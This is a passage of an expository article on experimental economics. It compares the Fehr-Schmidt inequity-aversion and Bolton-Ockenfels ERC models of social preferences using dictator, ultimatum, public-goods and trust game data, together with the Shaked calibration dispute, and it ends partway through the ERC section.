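# Equity and Efficiency in Social Preferences: The Fehr-Schmidt, Bolton-Ockenfels and Charness-Rabin Models Compared

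## The games and the behaviour to be explained

Social preferences are preferences about other people's material payoffs as well as one's own. Economists infer them from experiments in which people give up real money to help or hurt strangers. Three formal models dominate the subject. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that people dislike gaps between their own payoff and the payoffs of others. Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) assume that people want an equal share of the total. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, argue instead that most people want to raise the group's total payoff and the payoff of its poorest member.

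All three models are utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person could bring about, and the person picks the outcome with the highest number. For a self-interested person, that number is the person's own money, U = self. A social preference puts other people's payoffs into the formula. The simplest version, U = self + w × other, gives the other person's money a fixed weight w.

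Two-person allocations list the other person's payoff first and the decider's second. Suppose the decider chooses between (0, 10) and (9, 7), so giving up 3 dollars brings the other person 9. A self-interested decider keeps the 10. A decider who puts a weight of w = 0.4 on the other person's payoff compares 10 with 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.6 and gives up the 3 dollars. Any weight above one third leads to the same choice. If the weight is negative, the decider will pay to make someone else poorer.

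Outside the laboratory it is hard to tell such a preference from self-interest. Someone who helps a neighbour may expect help in return, or may want a good name. Experimenters therefore pay people for a single anonymous decision, which removes both motives. Help that people give under these conditions is called baseline prosociality. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2023) defend the method as conservative, though they concede that it may lose important aspects of real social relations.

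### Five games

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything, but actual dictators give away about 20 percent on average. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, report that about a fifth split the money equally and about a third give nothing. These proportions vary considerably with the design. Giving falls by about half under double-blind rules, which keep even the experimenter from knowing who gave what. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) offered dictators only two options, (10, 10) and (2, 18), 76 percent chose the equal split, far more than when dictators can name any amount. Engelmann and Strobel judge the dictator game less robust to such changes than the other standard games, so the 20 percent figure is best taken as the result of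 one common design.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the money is divided as proposed; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this would offer the smallest possible amount. Hardly anyone plays this way. In nine sets of results pooled by Fehr and Schmidt, covering 875 offers, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and under 4 percent were below 20 percent. Responders often rejected low offers, and did so more often the lower the offer was. Large stakes made little difference. When Cameron ran the game in Indonesia for 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for the subjects, 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent.

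A proposer who offers 40 percent may want to be fair or may only fear rejection. Dictators, whose offers cannot be rejected, give about half as much, which suggests that proposers have both motives. The responder's choice is easier to interpret. A responder who rejects an (8, 2) split gives up 2 dollars to take 8 from the proposer, and strategic caution cannot explain this because the game ends there.

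Public-goods games move the conflict into a group. Each of n members receives y dollars and decides how much of it, g, to put into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot then pays m dollars to every member, whether or not that member contributed:

payoff = y − g + m × (total in the pot), with m between 1/n and 1.

Each dollar a member contributes costs that member 1 − m, since m is below 1, but makes the group richer because m is above 1/n. With four members, 20 dollars each and m = 0.4, everyone ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 dollars if all contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one member holds back while the other three contribute everything, that member ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 dollars and the contributors with 24 each. A member earns more by holding back whatever the others do, so a group of money-maximisers contributes nothing.

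In one-shot versions, people contribute far more than that, between 40 and 60 percent of the amount that would be best for the group, according to a survey by Dawes and Thaler cited in Rabin (1993), *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. Contributions fall when the game is repeated. Fehr and Schmidt collected results from the final rounds of twelve sets of repeated games, when players know the rules well and have no later rounds to consider. Of the 1,042 subjects, 73 percent contributed nothing. Fewer subjects contributed nothing when the return on the pot, m, was higher. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, the share was 83 percent when m was 0.3 and 57 percent when it was 0.75.

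Contributions rise when members can punish each other. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (1996), each member saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. If everyone maximised their own earnings, nobody would pay to punish, so the threat would be empty and contributions would stay at zero. But roughly 80 percent of subjects contributed everything in the final round. The same people had mostly contributed little or nothing in the version without punishment, so it is hard to attribute the difference to who took part.

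The prisoner's dilemma is a public-goods game for two people who can contribute all or nothing. With 20 dollars each and m = 0.75, the allocations, again as (other, self), are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Self cooperates** | (30, 30) | (35, 15) |
| **Self defects** | (15, 35) | (20, 20) |

Defecting earns the decider 5 dollars more in either column, but if both players defect, each earns 10 dollars less than if both cooperate. Some people cooperate even in anonymous one-shot play. To find out when, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the payoffs across three experiments with 1,993 participants in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Their most robust result was that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which here is the increase from 20 to 30 dollars. A money-maximiser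 would ignore this gain, because defecting pays more however large it is.

The trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and both have more than two options. Two players start with 10 dollars each. The trustor sends any part of the 10 dollars to the trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee sends back any amount. If the trustor sends everything, the trustee holds 40 dollars and could return 20, which would double both players' money. A money-maximising trustee returns nothing, and a trustor who expects this sends nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the original experiment as one-shot and double-blind, so reputation cannot explain the players' behaviour. The game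 has since become a standard instrument, and Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants.

The trustor's transfer is poor evidence of any single motive, since it mixes generosity with a bet on getting the money back. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that trustors lost money on average in the original study and in many later ones. The trustee is certain to earn the most by keeping everything, so a trustee who returns money shows some concern for the trustor or for repaying a favour.

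### Efficiency, maximin and Pareto damage

Giving in these games can serve several aims at once, and a three-person choice from Charness and Rabin's experiments helps to distinguish them. The person deciding, here called Carla, can either give Ann 900, Ben 300 and herself 600, or give all three 575 each.

If Carla wants only money for herself, she chooses the unequal allocation, which pays her 25 more. She also chooses it if she cares about efficiency, meaning the sum of everyone's payoffs, because it totals 1,800 and the equal allocation totals 1,725. Maximin, the aim of making the lowest payoff in the group as high as possible, favours the equal allocation (575, 575, 575), because the lowest payoff is 575 rather than 300. A dislike of unequal payoffs also favours the equal allocation.

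Efficiency in this sense differs from Pareto efficiency. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Both of Carla's options are Pareto efficient, because in a move from the unequal allocation to the equal one, Ann would lose 325 and Carla 25, but Ben would gain 275.

A third option, (600, 300, 600), gives Ann 300 less than (900, 300, 600) and gives nobody more. A choice that lowers someone's payoff and raises nobody's is Pareto-damaging. Carla would never make this choice to raise the total payoff or to help the poorest member, but she might make it if she dislikes having less than Ann.

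Rejections in the ultimatum game are the best-known Pareto-damaging choices, but researchers dispute the motive. A responder who rejects (8, 2) reduces the payoff gap from 6 to zero, but may also be retaliating against a stingy offer. Charness and Rabin object that the standard games almost always combine these motives, so a model based on disliking gaps can fit the data even if retaliation drives the rejections. *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (Kariv and Markovits, 2005) tested for such choices without provocation by giving dictators menus that included wasteful options, and found that people often chose them. When the waste reduced the other person's payoff, it usually widened the gap between the two, which is evidence against the view that all such behaviour is about equality.

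Baseline prosociality can also be explained in more than one way. If Carla anonymously picks (575, 575, 575), she pays 25 and Ben gains 275. Her choice alone does not show whether she wanted to help the poorest person or make everyone equal.

### The puzzle of the late 1990s

By the late 1990s economists had plenty of evidence both that people care about fairness and that they do not. The contrast was sharpest between bargaining and markets. Roth and colleagues (1991) replaced the single proposer in the ultimatum game with nine, who competed to have one responder accept their offer. In all four countries where they ran the experiment, the responder was getting practically the whole sum within five or six rounds, whereas ultimatum games in the same countries had produced the usual fairly even splits.

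Competition among responders had a similar effect in the proposer's favour. Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997) let several responders compete for one proposer's offer. By the fifth round the average offer had fallen to 15 percent, and 71 percent of responders would accept zero. This was one small study, but Fehr and Charness report that competing responders also accepted much more unequal offers in later work by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009).

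So people looked fair when they bargained in pairs and selfish when they competed. In groups they also looked selfish until they could punish one another, and then they cooperated. Fehr and Schmidt called this "a bewildering variety of evidence". Competition or experience may wear social preferences away, though the high cooperation in the last round of the punishment experiment is evidence against experience being the whole explanation.

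A fixed weight on other people's money also fails to explain the behaviour. Under U = self + w × other, a responder would reject (8, 2) only if 2 + 8w is below zero, which requires w to be below −0.25. Someone with such a weight would give nothing as a dictator, while someone with a positive weight might give but would never reject. Since Fehr and Charness note that the same people help in some situations and harm in others, the weight has to change with the situation, and a model has to specify what changes it.

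Earlier work had suggested some answers. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, asked people how satisfied they would be with different outcomes of a dispute. Satisfaction depended on both their own payoff and the gap between it and the other party's, and people disliked being behind much more than being ahead. Bolton (1991), in *A Comparative Model of Bargaining*, proposed that bargainers act as if they were negotiating over both absolute and relative money. In Rabin's 1993 model, people sacrifice to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, so what a player wants depends on what the player believes about the other's intentions.

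### Wanting and choosing

A utility function describes what a person wants but not how they arrive at a choice, and some choices in the data look like mistakes. In an experiment by Andreoni and Miller that Engelmann and Strobel discuss, 6 percent of subjects reduced the value of both players' tokens even though the two already had equal amounts, which cost them money and could not make the outcome fairer. Fehr and Schmidt had a related difficulty with the final rounds of public-goods games, where their model fitted most people but did not explain roughly a quarter of the choices. They suggested in a footnote that a fundamental randomness in human choice might account for much of the remainder.

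A processing model describes how a person reaches a choice, such as how noisy the choice is, how long it takes, or what the person looks at before choosing. It can be combined with a utility function, which gives the difference in value between the options. The processing model then turns that difference into a probability of choosing each option and, in some versions, a response time. If Carla's utility for (575, 575, 575) is only slightly higher than for (900, 300, 600), a combined model might predict that she chooses the equal allocation six times in ten and decides slowly.

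## The Fehr-Schmidt model: disliking payoff gaps

A fixed weight on other people's money cannot explain why the same person might give money away as a dictator and destroy it as a responder. Fehr and Schmidt let the weight depend on who is richer. In their model people like money, dislike having less than others, and may also dislike having more. For two people the utility function is

U = self − alpha × (other − self), if the other person has more;

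U = self − beta × (self − other), if the decider has more.

Alpha is the utility a person loses for each dollar they are behind, and beta is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. When payoffs are equal, the person's utility is their own payoff.

To a responder, the ultimatum offer (8, 2) is worth 2 − 6 × alpha. Rejecting it is worth zero, so anyone with an alpha above one third rejects. If the same person divides 10 dollars as a dictator, keeping 8 is worth 8 − 6 × beta and splitting equally is worth 5, so anyone with a beta above 0.5 splits equally. One person can have both an alpha above one third and a beta above 0.5, and would then reject the (8, 2) offer as a responder and split the money equally as a dictator.

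In a group of n people, the decider compares payoffs with each of the others in turn:

U = own payoff − alpha/(n − 1) × (sum of gaps to everyone richer) − beta/(n − 1) × (sum of gaps to everyone poorer).

Carla, who chose between (900, 300, 600) and (575, 575, 575) for Ann, Ben and herself, is 300 behind Ann and 300 ahead of Ben in the unequal allocation. With n − 1 = 2, that allocation is worth 600 − 150 × alpha − 150 × beta to her. She prefers the equal one, worth 575, if alpha and beta add up to more than one sixth. The gap of 600 between Ann and Ben does not affect how she values the allocation. Fehr and Schmidt call this self-centred inequity aversion, because people mind only the gaps between themselves and others.

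The formula needs a reference group and a standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt use everyone in the experiment and an equal split, reasoning that subjects arrive as strangers and get their roles at random. They are less confident about these choices outside the laboratory. Bewley, for instance, found that workers in non-union firms compare their pay only with that of others in the same firm.

### What alpha and beta mean in dollars

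Fehr and Schmidt restrict beta to values from 0 to just below 1, and they assume that beta is no larger than alpha.

If a person who is ahead gives the other person one dollar, the gap shrinks by two dollars. The giver loses 1 in utility from the payment and gains 2 × beta from the smaller gap, so at beta = 0.5 the giver is indifferent. At beta = 1, a person would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider too implausible to allow. The lower limit of zero excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but argue that they would hardly change the results of the games in question. For example, a proposer who enjoys being ahead would only compete harder against rival proposers.

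Alpha has no upper limit. Suppose a person who is behind can pay 1 dollar to reduce the richer person's payoff by d dollars. This shrinks the gap by d − 1 dollars, so paying is worthwhile if alpha × (d − 1) is at least 1, which means d must be at least 1 + 1/alpha. A person with an alpha of 4 will pay 1 dollar to reduce the richer person's payoff by 1.25 dollars. The reduction must be at least 2 dollars if alpha is 1, and at least 3 dollars if alpha is 0.5.

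Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, based on satisfaction ratings that Loewenstein and colleagues collected. They compare this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that every additional dollar of inequality hurts as much as the one before. This keeps the algebra simple, but it implies that dictators give either nothing or exactly half, when many give other amounts.

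### Offers and rejections

Let the sum in the ultimatum game be 1 and the responder's share s. A responder offered less than half compares s − alpha × (1 − 2s) with the zero that both players get after a rejection. Solving for s gives the smallest acceptable share:

s = alpha / (1 + 2 × alpha).

A responder with an alpha of one third accepts offers of 20 percent or more. The threshold is 33 percent for an alpha of 1 and 44 percent for an alpha of 4, and it approaches but never reaches 50 percent as alpha rises. A responder offered half or more always accepts, because with beta below 1, any dislike of being ahead is too small to justify rejecting the offer and getting nothing.

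A proposer with a beta above 0.5 prefers an equal split and offers half. One with a lower beta wants to keep as much as possible, and would offer exactly the smallest share the responder would accept if the responder's alpha were known. Proposers usually do not know it, so they weigh a larger share for themselves against a greater risk of rejection. The model also predicts that nobody offers more than half and that higher offers are rejected less often, and both predictions match the data.

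### Why competition removes fairness

The same preferences produce a very different result when several proposers compete for one responder. With nine proposers, 10 dollars to divide and a highest offer of 6, the winning proposer keeps 4, the responder gets 6 and the other eight proposers get nothing. Each losing proposer is 6 behind the responder and 4 behind the winner, so a loser's utility is −10 × alpha/9. The two gaps add up to 10 whatever the winning offer is.

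Suppose one of the losers had offered a cent more and won. This proposer would have about 4 dollars, 2 less than the responder and 4 more than each of the eight losers, for a utility of 4 − 2 × alpha/9 − 32 × beta/9. Since beta is below 1, this is better than losing. The same reasoning applies to every offer below 10 dollars, so proposers keep outbidding one another until the responder gets everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome for any values of alpha and beta, even with two proposers.

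Even a strong dislike of inequality makes no difference here because no single proposer can prevent it. A proposer who refuses to bid lets a rival win and ends up poorer in a group that is just as unequal. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a variation to test this explanation, in which the winning proposer can withdraw the offer and leave everyone with nothing. A proposer with a high alpha might do so after a lopsided deal, so the responder might prefer an even split to a larger but riskier offer.

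The rules of the experiment matter too. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, pointed out that the responder could only accept or reject the highest offer. A responder free to choose among the offers would pick an equal split if their beta was above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 with nine proposers. Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in a reply under the same title, answered that most auctions also oblige the seller to take the highest bid. They added that Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr had since run the game with a free choice of offers, and that adding a second proposer was enough to move offers far from the equal split. The result seems to hold for realistic values of beta, though no longer for all values.

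Competition among responders has a similar but weaker effect. If another responder will accept an offer of zero, refusing it does not make the outcome any fairer. Responders could still get more by rejecting low offers together. Five responders, each with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, could sustain an offer of up to 22 percent, compared with the 33 percent that one such responder could demand with no competitors. A single responder with an alpha of zero would bring the offer down to zero, provided that the proposer's beta is not extreme.

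Labour markets differ because a worker who has been hired can still affect the employer's profit. Fehr and Schmidt discuss experiments in which workers competed for a job and the one hired then chose how hard to work. Wages did not collapse, and better-paid workers put in more effort. In the model, a low wage leaves the worker with less than the firm, so the worker does the minimum. A wage high enough to put the worker ahead gives someone with a high beta a reason to work harder, and the firm may profit from paying it.

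### Contributing and punishing

In the public-goods game, contributing a dollar costs the contributor 1 − m and gives each of the others m, so the contributor's position relative to every other member falls by exactly one dollar. For a person who is ahead of everyone else this is welcome, and is worth beta. Contributing can therefore only pay if beta exceeds 1 − m, or

m + beta > 1.

With m = 0.4, people with a beta below 0.6 contribute nothing whatever the others do. People with a higher beta are willing to match the contributions of others, but not to be exploited. If k of the other members contribute nothing, a further dollar puts the contributor further behind each of them, and the condition becomes

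beta × (n − 1 − k)/(n − 1) > (1 − m) + alpha × k/(n − 1).

In a group of four with m = 0.5, a member with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 contributes if the other three do, because the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5. If one of the others contributes nothing, the left side falls to 0.4 and the right side rises to 0.83. Since alpha is at least as large as beta, no values of alpha and beta would sustain cooperation in this group, so one selfish member is enough to make everyone contribute nothing.

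The condition is easier to meet in the prisoner's dilemma with m = 0.75. A player who expects the other to cooperate compares 30 dollars each from cooperating with a utility of 35 − 20 × beta from defecting, and cooperates if beta is above 0.25. If the players move in sequence, even a selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate, because a second mover with such a beta will cooperate in response. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated far more often than players who moved simultaneously.

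When members can punish each other, the effect of alpha reverses. Fehr and Gächter's experiment used groups of four and an m of 0.4, as in the earlier example where a lone free rider ended with 44 dollars and the three contributors with 24 each. Taking a dollar from another member cost roughly 20 cents. If one contributor pays 5 dollars to take 25 from the free rider, both end up with 19.

Punishing changes the punisher's utility from 24 − alpha × 20/3 to 19 − alpha × 10/3, because the gap of 20 to the free rider disappears but the two other contributors are now 5 ahead. The punisher is better off punishing if alpha is above 1.5. A potential free rider who knows that such a person is in the group would earn 19 dollars by free riding, compared with 32 under full cooperation, and therefore contributes, so nobody has to carry out the punishment.

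The punisher also needs a beta of at least 0.6 to be willing to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt call people with both characteristics "conditionally cooperative enforcers". A single enforcer with an alpha above 1.5 can discipline a group whose other members are all selfish. If two enforcers share the cost, an alpha of about 0.8 each is enough.

But this only shows that cooperation is possible. If everyone contributes nothing, payoffs are equal and nobody gains by contributing alone, so zero contributions are also an equilibrium, as is every level in between. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contributions because that outcome is equal and makes the group richest. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns how people coordinate and does not follow from the utility function.

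### One population for all the games

These results depend on how many people have which parameters. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple population based on the ultimatum game, inferring alpha from rejections and beta from offers. The 1999 paper lists the two parameters separately, and its appendix then joins them as follows:

| Share of people | Alpha | Smallest share accepted | Beta | Best offer as proposer |
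|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | any | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

The best offers follow from the thresholds. With $10 to divide, a selfish proposer who offers $2.50 keeps $7.50 if the responder accepts, but only 60 percent of responders do, so the proposer earns $4.50 on average. An offer of $3.33 is accepted by 90 percent and earns $6.00 on average, while an offer of $4.44 is accepted by everyone and earns $5.56. A selfish proposer therefore offers a third. Proposers with a beta above 0.235 prefer the safe offer of four ninths, and those with a beta above 0.5 offer half. This roughly matches actual behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt report that about 40 percent of proposers offered half, 30 percent offered between 40 and 50 percent, and the rest offered less.

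They then kept this population fixed and asked what it would do in four other games:

| Game | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Competing proposers | Responder gets everything | Responder got practically everything |
| Competing responders | 83% of groups contain someone who accepts zero, so the offer falls to zero | 71% of responders accepted zero |
| Public good, no punishment | About 3% of typical four-person groups could sustain contributions | 73% of people contributed nothing |
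| Public good with punishment | 61% of groups could sustain full contributions | About 80% of people contributed everything |

The chance that all four members of a group have a beta of 0.6 is 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.6 percent. The 61 percent is the chance that a group of four contains at least one person with an alpha of 4 or at least two with an alpha of 1.

Fehr and Schmidt called this a crude first test, and the table shows that three of the four comparisons match a share of groups with a share of individuals. Also, only the game with punishment distinguishes inequity aversion from pure money-maximising, because the first three predictions are almost the same under both theories. Those three predictions show that inequity aversion is compatible with selfish-looking behaviour, but not that it is present.

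### The dispute over the calibration

Shaked emailed his 2005 pamphlet to more than 300 game theorists and expanded its case in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006). Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They disputed the claim that a population derived from one game explains behaviour in others. That claim is persuasive only if the first game determines the population, but the ultimatum game does not determine it.

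Beta is the clearest case, because a proposer who offers half may have any beta from 0.5 to just below 1, yet Fehr and Schmidt assigned 0.6 to all such proposers. Shaked observed that this choice affects the model's predictions. In the punishment game, where m is 0.4, nobody would meet the conditions for an enforcer if beta were 0.59. If beta were 0.84, many proposers facing competing responders would no longer want to offer zero, and the predicted 83 percent would fall to 50. Since the results of both games were already available, Shaked concluded that Fehr and Schmidt had relied partly on those results to choose the value that the results were supposed to test.

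Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had chosen a beta of 0.6 because it was plausible. A person with this beta gives up a dollar if the other person gains at least 67 cents. They thought 0.8 was extreme, because a gain of 25 cents would then be enough. They acknowledged that 0.6 was "just sufficient, but very tight" for the punishment game, and that the game might not provide very strong evidence. Any value from 0.6 to 0.83 would have worked, which is a little under half of the range that the ultimatum game allows. The fit is therefore less fragile than the choice of 0.6 suggests, but it is not an independent prediction.

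Shaked also objected to the way the appendix pairs high alphas with high betas. Ultimatum data that record each person in only one role cannot reveal such a correlation, and without it there might be too few enforcers. Fehr and Schmidt defended the pairing as a plausible simplification, but they had a stronger defense. Given the separate lists of alphas and betas, their own restriction that beta cannot exceed alpha allows only this pairing. The 40 percent of people with a beta of 0.6 need an alpha of at least 0.6, and exactly 40 percent of the population has one. The 30 percent with a beta of 0.25 must then be those with an alpha of 0.5, which leaves only the selfish, whose alpha and beta are both zero.

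Another gap in the argument looks repairable. Fehr and Schmidt's proof for the punishment game assumes that everyone is either an enforcer or completely selfish, but the 30 percent of their population with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25 are neither. Shaked concluded that Fehr and Schmidt had not shown their population to be compatible with the experiment. Yet these people have even less reason to free-ride than the selfish do. In the example above, free-riding would leave them with 19 dollars in an unequal group, instead of 32 dollars in an equal one.

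Shaked's criticism of the game without punishment is harder to answer. The model implies that between 97 and 100 percent of people should contribute nothing in most of these experiments, but 73 percent did. Fehr and Schmidt attributed much of the difference to random choice and to people who gave very little, but did not report how many people gave very little. Binmore and Shaked accept that the model does no worse here than pure self-interest, but it also does no better, though one might expect a theory of social preferences to account for the people who contributed.

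Shaked's original charges included the mistaken claim that the result on free riding failed in a borderline case that covered 22 percent of the subjects. The 1999 paper stated the condition with the wrong inequality sign, but the proof was correct and included the borderline case.

The argument later widened to three studies of employment-style contracts, in which Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors assumed a different population, with 60 percent selfish and 40 percent having an alpha of 2 and a beta of 0.6. Shaked accused them of tailoring the population to the data. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had used the same two types in all three studies, and that solving these games for four types would have been very tedious. That is a fair reason to simplify, but the change moved the intermediate 30 percent into the selfish group, and Shaked calculated that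 in these games they would have behaved like the fair-minded workers.

The contract results were mixed. In one study, employers could promise a voluntary bonus after seeing how hard the employee had worked. The model predicted average effort closely (5.4 predicted, 5.2 observed) and the average wage of 15.0 exactly. But employers paid an average bonus of 10.4, while the model implied 6.2. The model's types would either keep everything or equalise payoffs, and many employers did neither. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that the model fitted individual behaviour less well. They argued that a model can still be useful if it explains a general pattern, such as why contracts with a voluntary bonus worked better than contracts in which employers paid a generous wage in advance and hoped for effort in return.

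Much of the quarrel was about how strongly Fehr and Schmidt had stated their results. In 1999 they wrote of a rough test and of one distribution consistent with the ultimatum data. In a later survey they wrote that the model "yields quantitatively accurate predictions across many bargaining, market and co-operation games". They defended the stronger wording by pointing to their newer experiments, including the contract studies. This defence is unconvincing because those studies used a different population and, by Fehr and Schmidt's own account, were not meant to test inequity aversion.

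Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain the data by social norms. In their view, people bring various norms into the laboratory, the description of the game triggers one of them, and the resulting behaviour lasts only if it is close to an equilibrium for money-maximisers. Fehr and Schmidt objected that this explanation could fit any result. Every division of the money is such an equilibrium in both the ultimatum game and the game with competing proposers, so without a theory of which norm applies, norms could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily. But inequity aversion rules out offers above half in the ultimatum game and requires an offer of everything when proposers compete.

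Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, defended Fehr and Schmidt by arguing that researchers should be sceptical about accepting a theory, not about proposing one, and that the evidence for social preferences comes from many experiments that do not depend on this calibration. In their rejoinder, *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had refuted any of their factual claims. They also wrote that they regarded social preferences as real, so the two sides now disagreed mainly about how much one set of parameters had explained.

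None of this affects the propositions, which Binmore and Shaked did not contest. They establish that people who dislike inequality may behave selfishly when they cannot prevent it, and that a few such people can discipline a selfish majority when they can punish. The 1999 calibration adds an example of a population that roughly fits several games at once, but it is not evidence that alpha and beta take these values. Estimating them requires more information than offers and rejections. For example, in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) also asked proposers in a large representative Dutch sample what they expected responders to do, which helps distinguish proposers who want to be fair from those who fear rejection.

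## The Bolton-Ockenfels model: wanting an equal share

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, Carla compares her payoff with Ann's and then with Ben's. In *ERC*, Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) assume that she compares it only with the group's total. She cares how much money she gets and what fraction of the total that is. The title stands for equity, reciprocity and competition, because the paper applies this idea to bargaining, games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and markets.

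### Money and share

Bolton and Ockenfels call their utility function a motivation function and write it as v(own payoff, phi). Phi is the person's relative share:

phi = own payoff / total payoff of the group, if the total is above zero;

phi = 1/n, if the total is zero.

Payoffs cannot be negative. At a given share, people prefer more money, and an extra dollar is worth no more to a rich person than to a poor one. At a given payoff, v is highest when the share phi is 1/n, and it falls increasingly steeply as the share moves away from 1/n in either direction. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) lists these conditions formally. Many functions meet them, so ERC is a family of utility functions, whereas Fehr and Schmidt gave a single formula.

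The model's explanation of the ultimatum game depends on its rule for a total of zero. After a rejection both players have nothing, so each player's share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the model counted this as a share of zero, the responder would lose both money and relative standing by rejecting, and nobody would ever reject. The model counts it as an equal share instead, so a responder who rejects a low offer gains an equal share.

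### One dictator and one responder

For two people, a simple function that meets the conditions is

v = a × payoff − (b/2) × (phi − 1/2)².

Here a is the weight on money and b the weight on having an equal share. Let a be 1 and b be 100, with 10 dollars to divide. A dictator who keeps a share k gets

10k − 50 × (k − 1/2)².

As k rises, the extra money raises utility at a constant rate of 10, while the growing inequality lowers it at a rate of 100 × (k − 1/2). The two rates are equal at k = 0.6, so the dictator keeps 6 dollars and gives 4.

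A responder with the same preferences who accepts a share s gets 10s − 50 × (s − 1/2)². Rejecting gives no money and, by the rule above, an equal share, which is worth exactly zero. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

s² − 1.2s + 0.25 = 0,

and the solution below one half is s = 0.268. The responder therefore rejects anything under about 27 percent. An offer of 3 dollars is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and an offer of 2 dollars is worth 2 − 4.5 = −2.5.

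Other values of b, with a still at 1, give other combinations:

| b | Share kept as dictator | Smallest share accepted as responder |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 13% |
| 50 | 70% | 21% |
| 100 | 60% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 41% |

The person in the first row gives nothing as a dictator but still rejects an offer of 1 dollar. In this formula, both columns depend only on the ratio of b to a, so they change together. In the general model, they can vary separately.

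Bolton and Ockenfels describe each person by these two thresholds, and a population by the distribution of those thresholds. An experimenter can observe both thresholds by having each person play both roles, whereas ultimatum offers do not determine beta. But two thresholds from a two-person game do not determine the whole function, so an experimenter cannot tell from them what the same person would do in a larger group or with more money at stake.

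Players know their own thresholds but not the other player's. Suppose the four types in the table are equally common. If a proposer offers $2.70, three responders in four accept, and the proposer earns about $5.48 on average. Everyone accepts $4.10, which leaves the proposer $5.90. The first three types therefore offer $4.10, including the one who would give nothing as a dictator, and the fourth offers $4.90. These proportions are invented, but the result resembles real play. In *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the experiments, Cooper and Kagel (2013) put the offer that earns proposers the most at around 40 to 45 percent of the total.

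### Shares instead of gaps

For two people, the share and the gap usually rank outcomes in the same way, but they respond differently when the amount of money changes. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every utility by ten and changes no decision. In ERC, the share stays the same while the money grows, so money gradually outweighs the concern for an equal share. With 100 dollars to divide, the person with b = 100 keeps everything as a dictator and accepts any offer above 9 percent.

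Rejections become rarer as stakes rise. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Slonim and Roth in the Slovak Republic, where responders rejected 26 percent of offers below half when the stakes were small and 14 percent when the stakes reached about three months' wages. Andersen and colleagues multiplied the stakes by a thousand and used instructions that encouraged low offers. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered under 20 percent, and responders rejected only 1 offer in 24. These results count in favour of ERC, although a Fehr-Schmidt function with diminishing returns to inequality could also be made to fit them.

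Andreoni and Miller's experiment, in which some dictators could change only the value of the two players' tokens, is evidence against ERC. Lowering the value shrinks both payoffs in proportion, which narrows the gap between them but leaves the shares unchanged. An ERC dictator would never lower it except to zero, where the model treats the shares as equal. Engelmann and Strobel report that 22 percent of subjects lowered the value when they held fewer tokens than the other person, and that only one subject chose zero. The linear Fehr-Schmidt formula also fails to explain this, since it implies that people choose either the highest or the lowest value. A curved version could explain a partial reduction, but no version of ERC can.

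### Exact halves

About a fifth of dictators split the money equally, which is hard to explain with ERC because v is smooth. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so a very small step away from an equal share barely lowers utility, while the extra money raises it by more. Take a dictator with b = 1,000 who is about to split $10 equally. Keeping one more cent adds 0.01 to utility for the money and subtracts 0.0005 for the unequal share. The dictator therefore keeps that cent and more, up to a total of $5.10.

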